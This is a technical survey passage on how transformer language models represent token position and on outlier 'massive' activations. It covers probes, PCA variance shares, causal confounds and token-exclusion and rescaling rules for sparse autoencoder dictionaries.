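In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and no position encoding. The largest reached a perplexity of 13.10, almost the same as the 13.05 of a model with learned position vectors. At the time, it was still common to assume that transformers needed to be given position information.

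The team then trained a small nonlinear probe on each layer to predict a token's position. The probe failed on the first layer but succeeded within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as on the model with learned vectors, although its predictions became less precise later in the sequence. The team suggested that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens come before each one. In support of this, a model with no causal mask failed to learn when its position encoding was removed, reaching a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 with the encoding.

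A simple calculation shows how the mask can do this. Suppose that a token spreads its attention evenly over $t$ candidates (itself and all the tokens before it), and that their value vectors $v_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The attention output is the average of these vectors, so the variance of each coordinate is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\right) = \frac{1}{t^2}\cdot t\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{t}$$

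The typical length of the output therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, even without training. A token with 100 candidates gets an output about a tenth as long as the first token's.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) derives this result for an untrained network of GPT-2's size. The network's random weights are so small that all candidates get nearly equal scores, so the assumption of even attention is realistic. With the paper's settings, the variance per coordinate is about $0.094/t$ for the attention output and 0.0004 for the token's own vector. After the first attention block, the first token's activation is therefore about 13 times as long as the 512th token's.

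The signal fades quickly, as the variance roughly halves between the first and second tokens but changes by less than 0.1% between the 500th and the 501st. Chi and colleagues use this to explain why the earlier probes were less precise later in the sequence. They also explain that the model without a mask failed because every token averaged over the whole sequence, which makes the variance the same everywhere.

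Training weakens this signal. In a trained model without position encoding, Chi and colleagues found the predicted decline in the lowest layer, but the higher layers departed from it. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed that similarity between activations is a better signal than their variance. Two tokens that are close together average over almost the same candidates. With even attention, the outputs of tokens with $s$ and $t$ candidates, where $s$ is smaller, have an expected cosine similarity of about

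$$\sqrt{s/t}$$

This is 0.995 for 100 and 101 candidates, but 0.5 for 100 and 400.

Zuo and colleagues compared the two signals by training small models on tasks with digits and measuring how often each signal put pairs of tokens in the right order. In the last layer of the addition model, similarity was right 85% of the time and variance 51%, which is about chance. In a model trained on an ordering task, the figures were 76% and 43%. They don't think the two signals together fully explain how these models solve tasks that depend on position.

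Neither signal would show up in Song and Zhong's position component. If the values have the same average at every position, averaging more of them reduces the output's norm without changing its mean, so $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is 0 throughout. A linear probe couldn't use the signal either. A position component of zero seems hard to reconcile with the smooth curves in trained models.

Normalization offers one way to get from length to direction. Suppose again, as in the small model of position 0, that values of length 1 share a common component of length $\alpha$, so that averaging shrinks only the rest. When the next normalization step restores the vector's length, the common component makes up a fraction of about

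$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)/t}}$$

If $\alpha^2$ is 0.1, this is 0.32 for the first token, 0.73 for the tenth and 0.96 for the hundredth. The later blocks therefore receive a vector that moves towards a fixed direction as position increases, so the mean of anything they write from it can depend on position. This argument is only a sketch, but it predicts rapid change near the start of a sequence and slow change later, which is also seen in trained models.

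### Following position through trained models

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, compared encodings more directly. They continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama-style model in several versions, including ones with rotary encoding, ALiBi and no encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct position means, but by the seventh layer every position had a distinct mean.

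Position information seems to spread from the first few tokens to the rest. In model versions where each token can attend only to the previous 512, the number of distinct position means grew by about 512 with each layer, as expected if the information advances one attention window at a time. In the model without position encoding, deleting the position means of the first four tokens inside attention left the position means of tokens after 256 with a cosine similarity of -0.18 to the originals. Deleting the position means of tokens 4 to 256 instead left the similarity at 0.91. But the first deletion also raised perplexity from 7.6 to over 1,000, so some of its effect may come from general damage to the model.

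In ordinary rotary models, Ruscio and colleagues measured how much two tokens' absolute positions help predict the attention between them, beyond what their distance predicts. Nearly all of the effect was in the first 25 positions. They attributed 80% of the effect in the first five positions to the causal mask in a Qwen model, 62% in a Llama model and 49% in a Mistral model, and the rest to the residual stream. To get these figures, they removed the mask from trained models and assumed that this leaves the residual stream's contribution unchanged, which can only be approximately true. When they also replaced the BOS token's embedding in the Llama model, 40% of the residual stream's contribution to the earliest positions disappeared. The first token can therefore affect other tokens' activations even in a table that leaves it out.

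### Position in untrained networks

Researchers sometimes repeat an analysis on an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture but random weights. If a probe does equally well on the copy, its success can't depend on anything the model has learned. The probe may instead be using token identity or position, since the causal mask affects activations even without training.

Untrained copies of a model don't have massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) held about 92% of the variance in the middle layers of trained Pythia-160M, a small rotary model, but between 4% and 5% in three untrained copies. In the trained model, PC1's share rises from 5% in the embeddings to 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3, then falls to 6% after the final normalization.

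Untrained copies also lack the learned part of the gradual effect. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that, in models without position encoding, attention's dependence on position can develop only at a limited rate during training. An untrained GPT-2 has position vectors, but they are random and don't form a smooth curve.

The position signal in an untrained network can also be hard for a probe to use. Zuo and colleagues fitted nonlinear probes to sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on the digits 0 to 4. In untrained networks, probes given the activations did worse than probes given only the activations' variance or similarity. Chi and colleagues recovered position from the activations of an untrained network, but they gave the network random vectors as input, so their probe couldn't rely on the identity of particular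 tokens.

An untrained control can reveal position effects that come from the architecture, but it misses massive activations and most of what training adds. A probe that works on the trained model and fails on the untrained copy may still be using position.

### Predicting position from activations

Delisle and Tan also tested how well linear regression can predict position from activations in the middle layers of trained models. They fitted ridge regressions, which penalize large weights, and evaluated them on separate articles. The table gives the R² for predictions from PC1 alone, the full activation, and the activation with PC1 removed.

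| Model | PC1 alone | Full activation | PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.170 | 0.988 | 0.826 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.185 | 0.915 | 0.882 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.208 | 0.936 | 0.931 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.167 | 0.949 | 0.739 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.189 | 0.959 | 0.948 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.258 | 0.967 | 0.675 |

The target is the logarithm of the position, so the difference between positions 10 and 20 counts as much as the one between 100 and 200. If positions are spread evenly, their natural logarithm has a variance of about 1. An R² of 0.95 then means a typical error of about 0.22 on the log scale, or roughly a quarter of the position. The prediction would be off by 2 or 3 tokens at position 10 and by about 25 at position 100. This is accurate enough to tell the beginning of a text from its end, but not to identify individual positions late in the sequence.

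PC1 mostly separates the outlier tokens from the rest, so it carries little information about gradual change. In a 100-token sequence, a predictor given only which token came first would already have an R² of about 0.16. In GPT-2, the better random directions slightly outperformed PC1, with an R² of 0.21. Removing PC1 noticeably lowers the R² in Llama, Gemma and GPT-2, but most of the position information remains in all of these models.

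Rotary models do nearly as well as GPT-2 on this test, even though their position component appeared much smaller in Song and Zhong's comparison. Both results can hold because a linear probe can use a direction with very little variance, as long as activations along it vary consistently with position. A small position component may therefore confound a probe while hardly affecting a clustering.

These figures are also much higher than those for the rotary version of NeoBERT, but that model has no causal mask, and the target there was position rather than its logarithm.

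### Positions beyond the training length

All of these measurements used texts no longer than the models had seen in training. Position information can change abruptly in longer texts. In most of the model versions that Dong and colleagues trained on 2,048-token texts, the position means beyond token 2,048 quickly moved away from the earlier ones. They stayed stable in only two versions, one with an 80-token attention window and one that combined a 512-token window with rotary encoding.

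*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) points out that learned position vectors for positions beyond the longest training text are never used during training. They keep their random starting values or, if training uses weight decay, shrink towards zero.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested probes beyond the training length. They trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens, using a form of sparse attention in which each token attends to a few selected chunks. They fitted a nonlinear probe to each layer and compared its average error with the 2,016-token average error from always guessing the same position.

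| Position encoding | Reduction in error after 10,000 training steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 47% |
| T5: learned adjustments to attention for each range of distances | 33% | 37% |
| HoPE: rotary encoding without its slowest rotations | 14% | 15% |

Position was therefore easiest to predict in the model with no positional encoding. Even in that model, the average error was over 1,000 tokens, so these probes were much less precise than one might expect from the high R² values for shorter texts.

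The team then applied the fitted probes unchanged to texts of 32,000 tokens. In the models with no position encoding and those with T5 encoding, probes on the intermediate layers stayed fairly accurate up to about 16,000 tokens, but their errors grew after that. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a similar failure in other models without position encoding.

They interpret this as positional overfitting, in which the model learns patterns of absolute position that hold only within its training length. As position became easier to predict in the model without positional encoding, its accuracy at retrieving information from 128,000-token texts fell from 42% to 1%, while accuracy at 8,000 tokens rose from 82% to 89%. The evidence is only a correlation across a few small models. The growing probe errors are also weak evidence on their own, because a nonlinear probe may fail outside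 the range it was fitted on even if the model's encoding of position continues smoothly. For the same reason, researchers can't assume that a position effect measured on short texts has the same form in longer ones.

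## Measuring position effects and deciding whether to remove them

Published figures are only a rough guide to a new dataset, so a researcher should measure position effects on the same table of activations that the analysis will use. Four checks cover both the outliers and the gradual change:

1. Plot the length of the activations against position.
2. Calculate PC1's share of the variance with and without the suspected outlier tokens.
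3. Regress the activations on position.
4. Test how well position alone predicts the labels.

The outliers come first because a few of them can swamp the regression.

### Length by position

A few hundred texts are enough for this plot, which should show the median and maximum length at each position. The median shows outliers that occur at the same place in every text, usually position 0, while the maximum also shows those that occur in only a few texts, such as outliers on line breaks.

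Every layer is worth plotting once. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the first token's activation suddenly grows at the same layer for every text (layer 5 in Pythia-410M). Some models, including Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, develop their massive activations in more than one stage, so the first jump may not be the last.

Ten times the median length is a reasonable cutoff for an outlier. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, the same 0.8% of tokens, or about one in each 128-token text, exceeded each cutoff, so no token's length was between 5 and 20 times the median. At layer 30, no tokens exceeded the cutoff of 20, but about 0.8% still exceeded the cutoffs of 5 and 10.

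The researcher should deal with any tokens above the cutoff before running the next checks. These tokens should be listed with their positions, since they may not all be at position 0.

### PC1's share of the variance

The second check is to fit PCA to all the tokens and then again without the listed outliers. When there are no outliers, PC1 often explains only a few percent of the variance. If its share is high at first and then falls to that level, the listed tokens were responsible. If it stays high, as it does in Qwen-2.5-7B when only position 0 is left out, the researcher should look at the tokens with the most extreme values along PC1.

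Those tokens are not always positional outliers. In a dataset that is half English and half computer code, PC1 might separate English from code. Comparing each token's value along PC1 with the length of its activation vector helps distinguish these cases. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between value and length, both among first tokens and among the rest. There is no reason to expect such a high correlation if PC1 separates English from code.

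No agreed threshold exists for PC1's share, but its effect on an SAE's score gives some guidance. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{content FVU}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

The reported error is too low by a factor of 1.25 when PC1's share $w_1$ is 20%, 2 when it is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 1,000 when it is 99.9%. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in nine models. PC1 also contributes the same share of the average squared distance between two randomly chosen tokens, which matters for clustering. A share below about 20% therefore distorts these averages only slightly, while above 50% they mostly describe PC1.

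### How the share depends on text length

A simple example shows where these shares come from. Suppose that each text has $T$ tokens, and that one of them lies a distance $M$ from the average of the others, always in the same direction. The ordinary tokens have a total variance of $s^2$, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. Along the outlier's direction, a fraction $1/T$ of the tokens is at $M$ and the rest are near 0, which gives a variance of

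$$M^2\cdot\frac{1}{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right) \approx \frac{M^2}{T}$$

Adding the ordinary variance gives a total of $M^2/T + s^2$. PC1's share is therefore

$$w_1 \approx \frac{M^2/T}{M^2/T + s^2} = \frac{M^2}{M^2 + T s^2}$$

This ignores the small part of the ordinary variance that lies along the same direction. The table compares the result for $M = 3000$ and $s = 100$ with Delisle and Tan's measurements on Pythia-160M.

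| Tokens per text | Example | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| 512 | 63.7% | 66.6% |
| 2,048 (2,049 for Pythia) | 30.5% | 33.0% |

The values of $M$ and $s$ are round numbers, not estimates for Pythia-160M, so the close match at 128 tokens is a coincidence. The fall is better evidence for the formula. Rearranging it gives

$$\frac{M^2}{s^2} = \frac{T\,w_1}{1-w_1}$$

which should be the same at every length. The Pythia measurements give 905, 1,022 and 1,011.

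Pythia-160M has more than one outlier per text, though, so leaving out position 0 lowers PC1's share only to 80.0% at 128 tokens and 55.0% at 512. When several outliers lie in the same direction, $M^2$ in the formula becomes the sum of their squared distances. Without position 0, the rearranged formula gives 509 and 624. The first token therefore contributes about 397 at both lengths, as expected if its activation hardly depends on the text, and later outliers contribute the rest.

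$T$ is the actual length of the texts, not the maximum the researcher sets. In another of Delisle and Tan's tests on Pythia-160M, raising the maximum from 128 to 512 tokens lowered PC1's share from 92.4% to 91.1%. Most of the texts were short, so the average length rose by only about a third.

The share is highest for datasets of short statements, which are common in probe studies. In the example, it would be 98% for texts of 20 tokens. Outliers can also cause problems in long texts, even when their share is low. At 2,048 tokens, the outlier is still 30 times as far from the mean as a typical token, and a clustering algorithm may well put it in its own cluster.

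Under this formula, the cutoff for outliers also depends on text length. PC1 accounts for half the variance when $M/s = \sqrt{T}$, which is about 11 at 128 tokens and 45 at 2,048. An outlier with $M/s = 10$ would account for 44% of the variance at 128 tokens and 5% at 2,048.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a similar result for activations without the mean subtracted. Let $c$ be the first activation's squared length divided by the sum of the others' squared lengths, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of that sum that lies along the first activation's direction. The share of the total squared length along the strongest direction is then at least

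$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

The bound holds because the first activation's own direction captures all of that activation's squared length and a fraction $\alpha$ of the other activations', and the strongest direction must capture at least as much. The bound is almost exact in the middle layers of Pythia-410M.

The bound also shows why the mean has to be subtracted before this check. If all activations point in roughly the same direction, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the share is high even without an outlier.

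The team also tested whether the BOS token's outlier activation causes the dominant direction in Llama 3 8B. They removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the BOS token, which kept its activation at most twice as long as the others. An entropy measure, which is low when a few directions dominate, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The outlier therefore produces the dominant direction.

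### Regression on position

With the outliers set aside, the researcher regresses the activations on position, using a separate category for each position. The fitted values are the position means, and the R² is the share of the variance that position explains. In the notation of Song and Zhong's decomposition, with $C$ texts,

$$R^2 = \frac{C\sum_t \lVert \mathrm{pos}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_{c,t}\lVert h_{c,t}-\mu\rVert^2}$$

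The R² is never exactly zero, because averages over a limited number of texts contain noise. Even if position has no effect, the R² is about $1/C$ for $C$ texts, or 1% for 100 texts. Shuffling the positions within each text and repeating the regression gives a direct estimate of this noise.

It is best to use only positions that every text reaches. Otherwise the means at late positions come only from long documents, and a difference between long and short documents looks like an effect of position.

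Whether to remove a position effect with an R² above the noise depends on the analysis. For clustering or PCA, what matters is how much variance position explains relative to the structure under study. If topic explains 24% of the variance and position explains 2%, position is unlikely to determine the clusters, but it probably will if those figures are reversed.

A low R² doesn't rule out a position effect on a probe, because a probe can use a direction that has very little variance. The analysis should therefore also include a regression that predicts position from the activations. The plot of activation lengths can't replace this step. In eight models, Delisle and Tan predicted the logarithm of position from the activation's length alone with an R² between 0.17 and 0.26, far below what they got from the full activation. Since position is so easy to decode from ordinary language models,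 a probe study on natural text should always check whether the labels vary with position too.

### Predicting the labels from position alone

The last check takes the least compute because it doesn't use the activations. The researcher fits a baseline that predicts the label from position alone, then tests it on held-out texts using the same metric as the planned probe. Splitting by text matters because neighbouring tokens often have the same label. For the same reason, the uncertainty in the score depends more on the number of texts than on the number of tokens.

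The correlation between label and position can be near zero even when the two are strongly related. In a set of emails, polite phrases might come mostly at the beginning and the end, a pattern that a predictor could easily detect by dividing each email into ten parts. The baseline should also include several measures of position, such as the distance from the start, the distance from the end and the fraction of the text covered. For example, a final answer may come at token 80 in one text and token 800 in another, but be near the end of both.

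If a baseline that predicts labels from position alone does no better than always guessing the most common label, position gives the probe little help on these data. Suppose the most common label covers 60% of the tokens. If the baseline reaches 61% accuracy on held-out texts, with an uncertainty of 3 points, removing the effect of position would gain little. If it reaches 80%, the researcher should balance the labels across positions or remove the effect of position, and report the baseline's accuracy beside the probe's.

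Clustering and SAEs start without labels, but their outputs can be used as labels. The researcher can then test how well a token's position predicts which cluster it belongs to, or whether a given latent is active on it.

### Deciding with causal diagrams

A strong position effect is not always a fault in the data. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains how to use causal diagrams, whose arrows point from cause to effect, to decide which variables to control for. Controlling for position means comparing activations at the same position or subtracting position's estimated effect.

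In the usual confound, position is a common cause:

$$\text{activation} \leftarrow \text{position} \rightarrow \text{label}$$

The activation and the label are then related even if the activation contains nothing about the concept. Controlling for position removes this connection, so here the researcher should remove it. Position doesn't have to cause the label itself. The conventions of a genre might determine both where a conclusion comes and how confident it sounds:

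$$\text{activation} \leftarrow \text{position} \leftarrow \text{genre} \rightarrow \text{label}$$

Controlling for position still breaks the connection, even if nobody recorded the genre.

The situation is different when position is a step on the path under study. Suppose that a researcher wants to know how an instruction to reason step by step changes the activation at the final answer. The instruction makes the response longer, so the answer comes later:

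$$\text{instruction} \rightarrow \text{position} \rightarrow \text{activation}$$

This path is part of the instruction's effect, and controlling for position removes it. When position only tracks a step on the path, such as how much reasoning the model has completed, controlling for position removes the path only partly.

Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, show that this mistake can make effects look larger or reverse their sign, as well as make them look smaller. In their simulation, education lowers the risk of breast cancer by reducing smoking but raises it through other paths. The total effect of education was an increase of 2 percentage points. Controlling for smoking removed the protective path and raised the estimate to 13 points.

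In a study of activations, controlling for position can increase an estimated effect by removing the part that acts through position. Suppose an instruction raises a confidence score by 0.3 at any given position, but also makes the answer come later, which lowers the score by 0.2. The total effect is 0.1, but the estimate after controlling for position is 0.3. A stronger result after removing position therefore doesn't prove that position was hiding the true effect.

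Controlling for position can even create a relationship between variables that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that responses are longer when the question is hard and when the model writes in a wordy style. Among responses of the same length, those to hard questions will tend to have a terser style, even if difficulty and style are unrelated overall. This risk arises mainly when the model determines the position, as with the last token of its answer.

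The correlations alone aren't enough to tell which diagram is right, because a common cause and an intermediate step can produce the same correlations. To help tell them apart, the researcher can put unrelated text in front of the same passage and see what changes. If the model's behaviour stays the same but the probe's output shifts, the probe is responding to position. If the model answers more confidently, then position or the added text has affected its confidence.

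### When position is the subject

In some studies, researchers want to understand position itself. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They inserted line breaks into ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model had usually inferred the width and predicted the breaks correctly.

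To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. The team then averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

The model uses the count in two steps. Certain attention heads compare it with the width of earlier lines, which gives an estimate of the space left. Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it expects next. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break:

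$$\text{position in line} \rightarrow \text{activation} \rightarrow \text{line break}$$

Two experiments support this account. In the first, deleting the main directions of the curve in an early layer noticeably raised the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. In the second, the team took one prompt and edited the activations of its last two tokens in three early layers, subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

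The subtraction in this experiment is the same operation as removing a position mean, except that position is counted in characters within the line instead of tokens within the text. Applying it to the whole table would delete the quantity under study. It could also delete other information, because a model may store several kinds in the same directions. The team thought this was unlikely here because almost every token uses the count.

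The study also shows that a token's index is only one kind of position. In text with 40-character lines, position in the line resets roughly every ten tokens, while the index keeps rising. A baseline that uses only the index could fail to predict a label that depends strongly on position in the line. For emails, source code and other text with short lines, the regression and the label check should also include position in the line.

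### Editing the table or the running model

Removing position from saved activations doesn't affect the model, but removing it while the model runs changes the input to every later layer and can severely damage the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan measured this damage by editing PC1 in a middle layer. In one version, they replaced each token's value along PC1 with the average over all tokens, and in another, with the average at that token's position. The table shows the resulting loss, which measures prediction error and equals the natural logarithm of perplexity.

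| Model | Unedited | PC1 set to overall average | PC1 set to position mean | Random direction set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 2.969 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 2.759 |

A direction can be essential to the model even when an analysis doesn't need it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting the variation along PC1 raises perplexity from about 13 to about 4,600. But linear probes on four text classification tasks averaged 86.2% accuracy with the full activations and 86.3% without PC1.

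The position means work perfectly in Llama because its outlier is the BOS token. This token is always at position 0 and has the same activation every time, so the mean there equals the original value. In Qwen, many outliers occur at positions that vary from text to text, so the position means fit them badly.

These results are consistent with the earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B, in which setting massive activations to their averages did no harm. That experiment averaged over only the outlier tokens' values and left the ordinary tokens alone. An average over all tokens is far too small for an outlier and slightly wrong for every other token.

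Restoring PC1 later doesn't necessarily repair the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the PC1 direction from the output of one early feed-forward block raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910. Restoring the original PC1 values in the middle of the network lowered it only to 10.819, as the layers in between had already run without the outlier. This probably matters so much partly because later tokens read from the first one. According to Ruscio and colleagues, the signal they receive depends on what the first token is.

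A study that edits activations, for example to steer the model or test an SAE, should therefore add the removed component back before the next layer runs. It should also report the loss after the same edit along a random direction. In these models, that random edit changed the loss by no more than about 0.01.

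## Excluding tokens and rescaling activations

The simplest way to deal with outlier tokens is to leave their rows out of the table. The model still reads the whole text, so the other rows don't change. Researchers mostly use one of five rules:

1. Drop the BOS token.
2. Drop position 0, whatever token is there.
3. Drop all special tokens, such as BOS, end-of-text and the markers between turns in a chat.
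4. Drop the first few positions.
5. Drop every token whose activation is longer than some cutoff.

These rules sound similar, but they often remove different tokens.

### Testing the exclusion rules

Delisle and Tan ran up to 128 tokens from each of 128 Wikipedia passages through six models and refitted PCA after each exclusion. The table gives PC1's share of the variance.

| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 | Also without special tokens |
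|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS in the input | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS in the input | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping position 0 is enough in GPT-2, and in Llama when the input starts with BOS. In Llama this loses no information about the text, because BOS has the same activation in every text. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a BOS token by default, so position 0 holds the first word or piece of a word. Dropping only BOS would therefore remove nothing in GPT-2, and PC1 would still explain 97% of the variance.

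In Pythia and Qwen, later outliers keep PC1 dominant after position 0 is excluded, but the effect of the exclusion is larger than the percentages suggest. In Qwen, PC1 has about 770 times as much variance as all the other directions combined before the exclusion, and about 310 times as much afterwards. Dropping position 0 therefore removes about 60% of the variance along PC1, which is far too little to stop it from dominating.

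Gemma seems to need a rule that covers all special tokens, even though its tokenizer adds only BOS here. This is probably because BOS is not always at index 0. Some tokenizers pad short texts on the left, which moves BOS to a later index.

The token counts support this explanation. Leaving BOS out of Gemma's input reduced the total by only 78 tokens, so the other 50 texts must have been long enough to fill the freed space with another token. With left padding, BOS would be at index 0 only in those 50 texts. Removing 50 of 128 equal outliers should lower PC1's share from 76.5% to about 66.5%, and the measured value is 66.7%. When Delisle and Tan raised the limit to 512 tokens, no text reached it, and dropping index 0 left the share unchanged at 70.8%. Researchers should therefore count positions from the first real token or find BOS by its token ID.

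The table doesn't include the rule of dropping the first few positions. This rule can work if the plot of maximum activation length by position shows that all the outliers come early. It also removes the positions where the gradual effect of position changes fastest. But it misses later outliers, such as a line break at position 60, and it can discard a lot of data. Dropping 25 positions removes about a fifth of a 128-token text and all of a 20-token statement.

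### Dropping tokens by length

A cutoff on activation length removes outliers at any token position. In Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen3-8B, dropping the longest 0.8% of tokens lowered PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18 and from 75% to 8% at layer 30. Ordinary activations usually get longer with depth, so a cutoff that works in an early layer can fail in a later one, as the cutoff of 20 times the median did at layer 30.

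*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) finds the attention sink in a similar way, by looking for the position with the largest activations in each model, because this is not always position 0. The paper also shows that the ratio of the largest value to the median size of a token's coordinates can rise during training even while the largest value is shrinking, because the median can fall faster. A cutoff based on median length could have the same problem when a researcher compares checkpoints. Listing the dropped tokens for each checkpoint would show whether the selection has changed.

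A cutoff on activation norm can remove tokens that the analysis needs. Researchers often apply a probe to the last token of a statement, which may be a full stop. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop in a text can have an unusually large norm, and in a one-sentence statement it is also the last token. The cutoff could then remove the probed token from every text. In that case, it is better to probe the token before the full stop, or to keep the full stop and remove the few coordinates with massive activations.

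The cutoff may also remove more tokens from one class than from another, for example if one class contains more line breaks. The researcher should report how many tokens the cutoff removes from each class and check that the classes are still comparable afterward.

The average activation needs recalculating after excluding any tokens. The outliers in Qwen-2.5-7B are so large that they pull the average far from the ordinary tokens. Under the previous section's simple model of PC1's share, the distance is at least three times the typical spread of the ordinary tokens. Subtracting the old average would leave every ordinary token with the same large offset.

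### Why the BOS setting has to match

Dropping the BOS row from the table leaves the other rows unchanged, but if BOS is left out of the model's input, another token becomes the first one and the activations of all later tokens can change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new first token becomes an outlier, and so do some later tokens, which is why PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after position 0 is removed. Owen and colleagues saw a related change in the attention of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained. Attention was concentrated on BOS when it was present, but was split between the starting token and a full stop without it.

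Gemma 2, by contrast, has massive activations only when BOS is present. Omitting BOS removes them, but Owen and colleagues found that it also worsened the predictions of every Gemma model they tested. The researcher would then be studying the model while it performs worse than usual.

A probe can fail if its inputs are prepared differently in fitting and in use. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on Llama activations with BOS in the input but the BOS row excluded from the training data. The remaining rows have no large values along the outlier direction, so a weight of 0.01 in that direction has little effect on the probe's score. If someone later uses the probe without BOS in the input, the first word might have a value of 3,000 along that direction. This would add 30 to the score before the sigmoid, giving a probability of almost exactly 1 whatever the word means.

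An input can easily end up with two BOS tokens by accident, because many chat templates already include one and a tokenizer with default settings may add another. Dropping position 0 then removes only one of them. Printing the first few tokens of an input will show the duplicate.

### What released dictionaries exclude

Several teams have released sets of SAEs, each with its own rule about which tokens to train on. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers Gemma 2, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers Gemma 3, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) covers Llama-3.1-8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

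| Dictionaries | Tokens left out of training | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | BOS, end-of-sequence and padding | one scalar, for an average squared length of 1 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | the same | one scalar, or one per layer for SAEs that cover several layers |
| Llama Scope | BOS and end-of-text | one scalar, for an average length of $\sqrt{d}$ |
| Qwen Scope | activations with extremely large length | not stated |

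He and colleagues put BOS at the start of every document and exclude its activation when training their dictionaries. This suits Llama-3.1-8B, where the outliers are almost entirely on BOS. Without BOS in the input, the dictionaries would receive outliers of a kind absent from their training data.

The Qwen team couldn't use the same rule because Qwen's tokenizer doesn't add BOS. *Qwen-Scope* reports that the extreme activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. It doesn't give the cutoff, so the 0.8% figure comes from Delisle and Tan's attempts to reproduce the filter.

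For Gemma 3, excluding special tokens may not be enough, since this family also has massive activations on ordinary words. Delisle and Tan's reconstruction scores for Gemma-3-1B allow a rough check, because the ratio of FVU to content FVU is at least the share of variance outside PC1. At layers 7 and 13 this ratio is below 0.5, so PC1 still holds more than half of the variance after the exclusion. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation shows only that PC1 holds at least 2%.

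Both Gemma Scope teams also left special tokens out of their evaluations, so their published scores don't measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct those tokens.

### Rescaling activations

Rescaling keeps every token's activation but changes its length (norm). The effect depends on whether position changes the activations' norm, their direction or both. In the formulas below, $x$ is an activation with $d$ coordinates, and $\mu$ is the average activation over the training data.

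The mildest method divides every activation by the same number:

$$x' = \frac{x}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) and both Gemma Scope teams use this formula. He et al. instead use the average length, with $c = \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Rescaling every activation by the same constant does not remove position-dependent differences in norm or direction. It also leaves PC1's share of the variance, cosine similarities and the FVU of a given reconstruction unchanged. Researchers rescale only so that they can use the same training settings for layers whose activations differ in size.

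*Llama Scope* rescales activations using their average length, so an activation ten times longer than average stays ten times longer. The paper describes this as normalizing the input to a length of $\sqrt{d}$, which is easy to misread as making every token's activation equally long.

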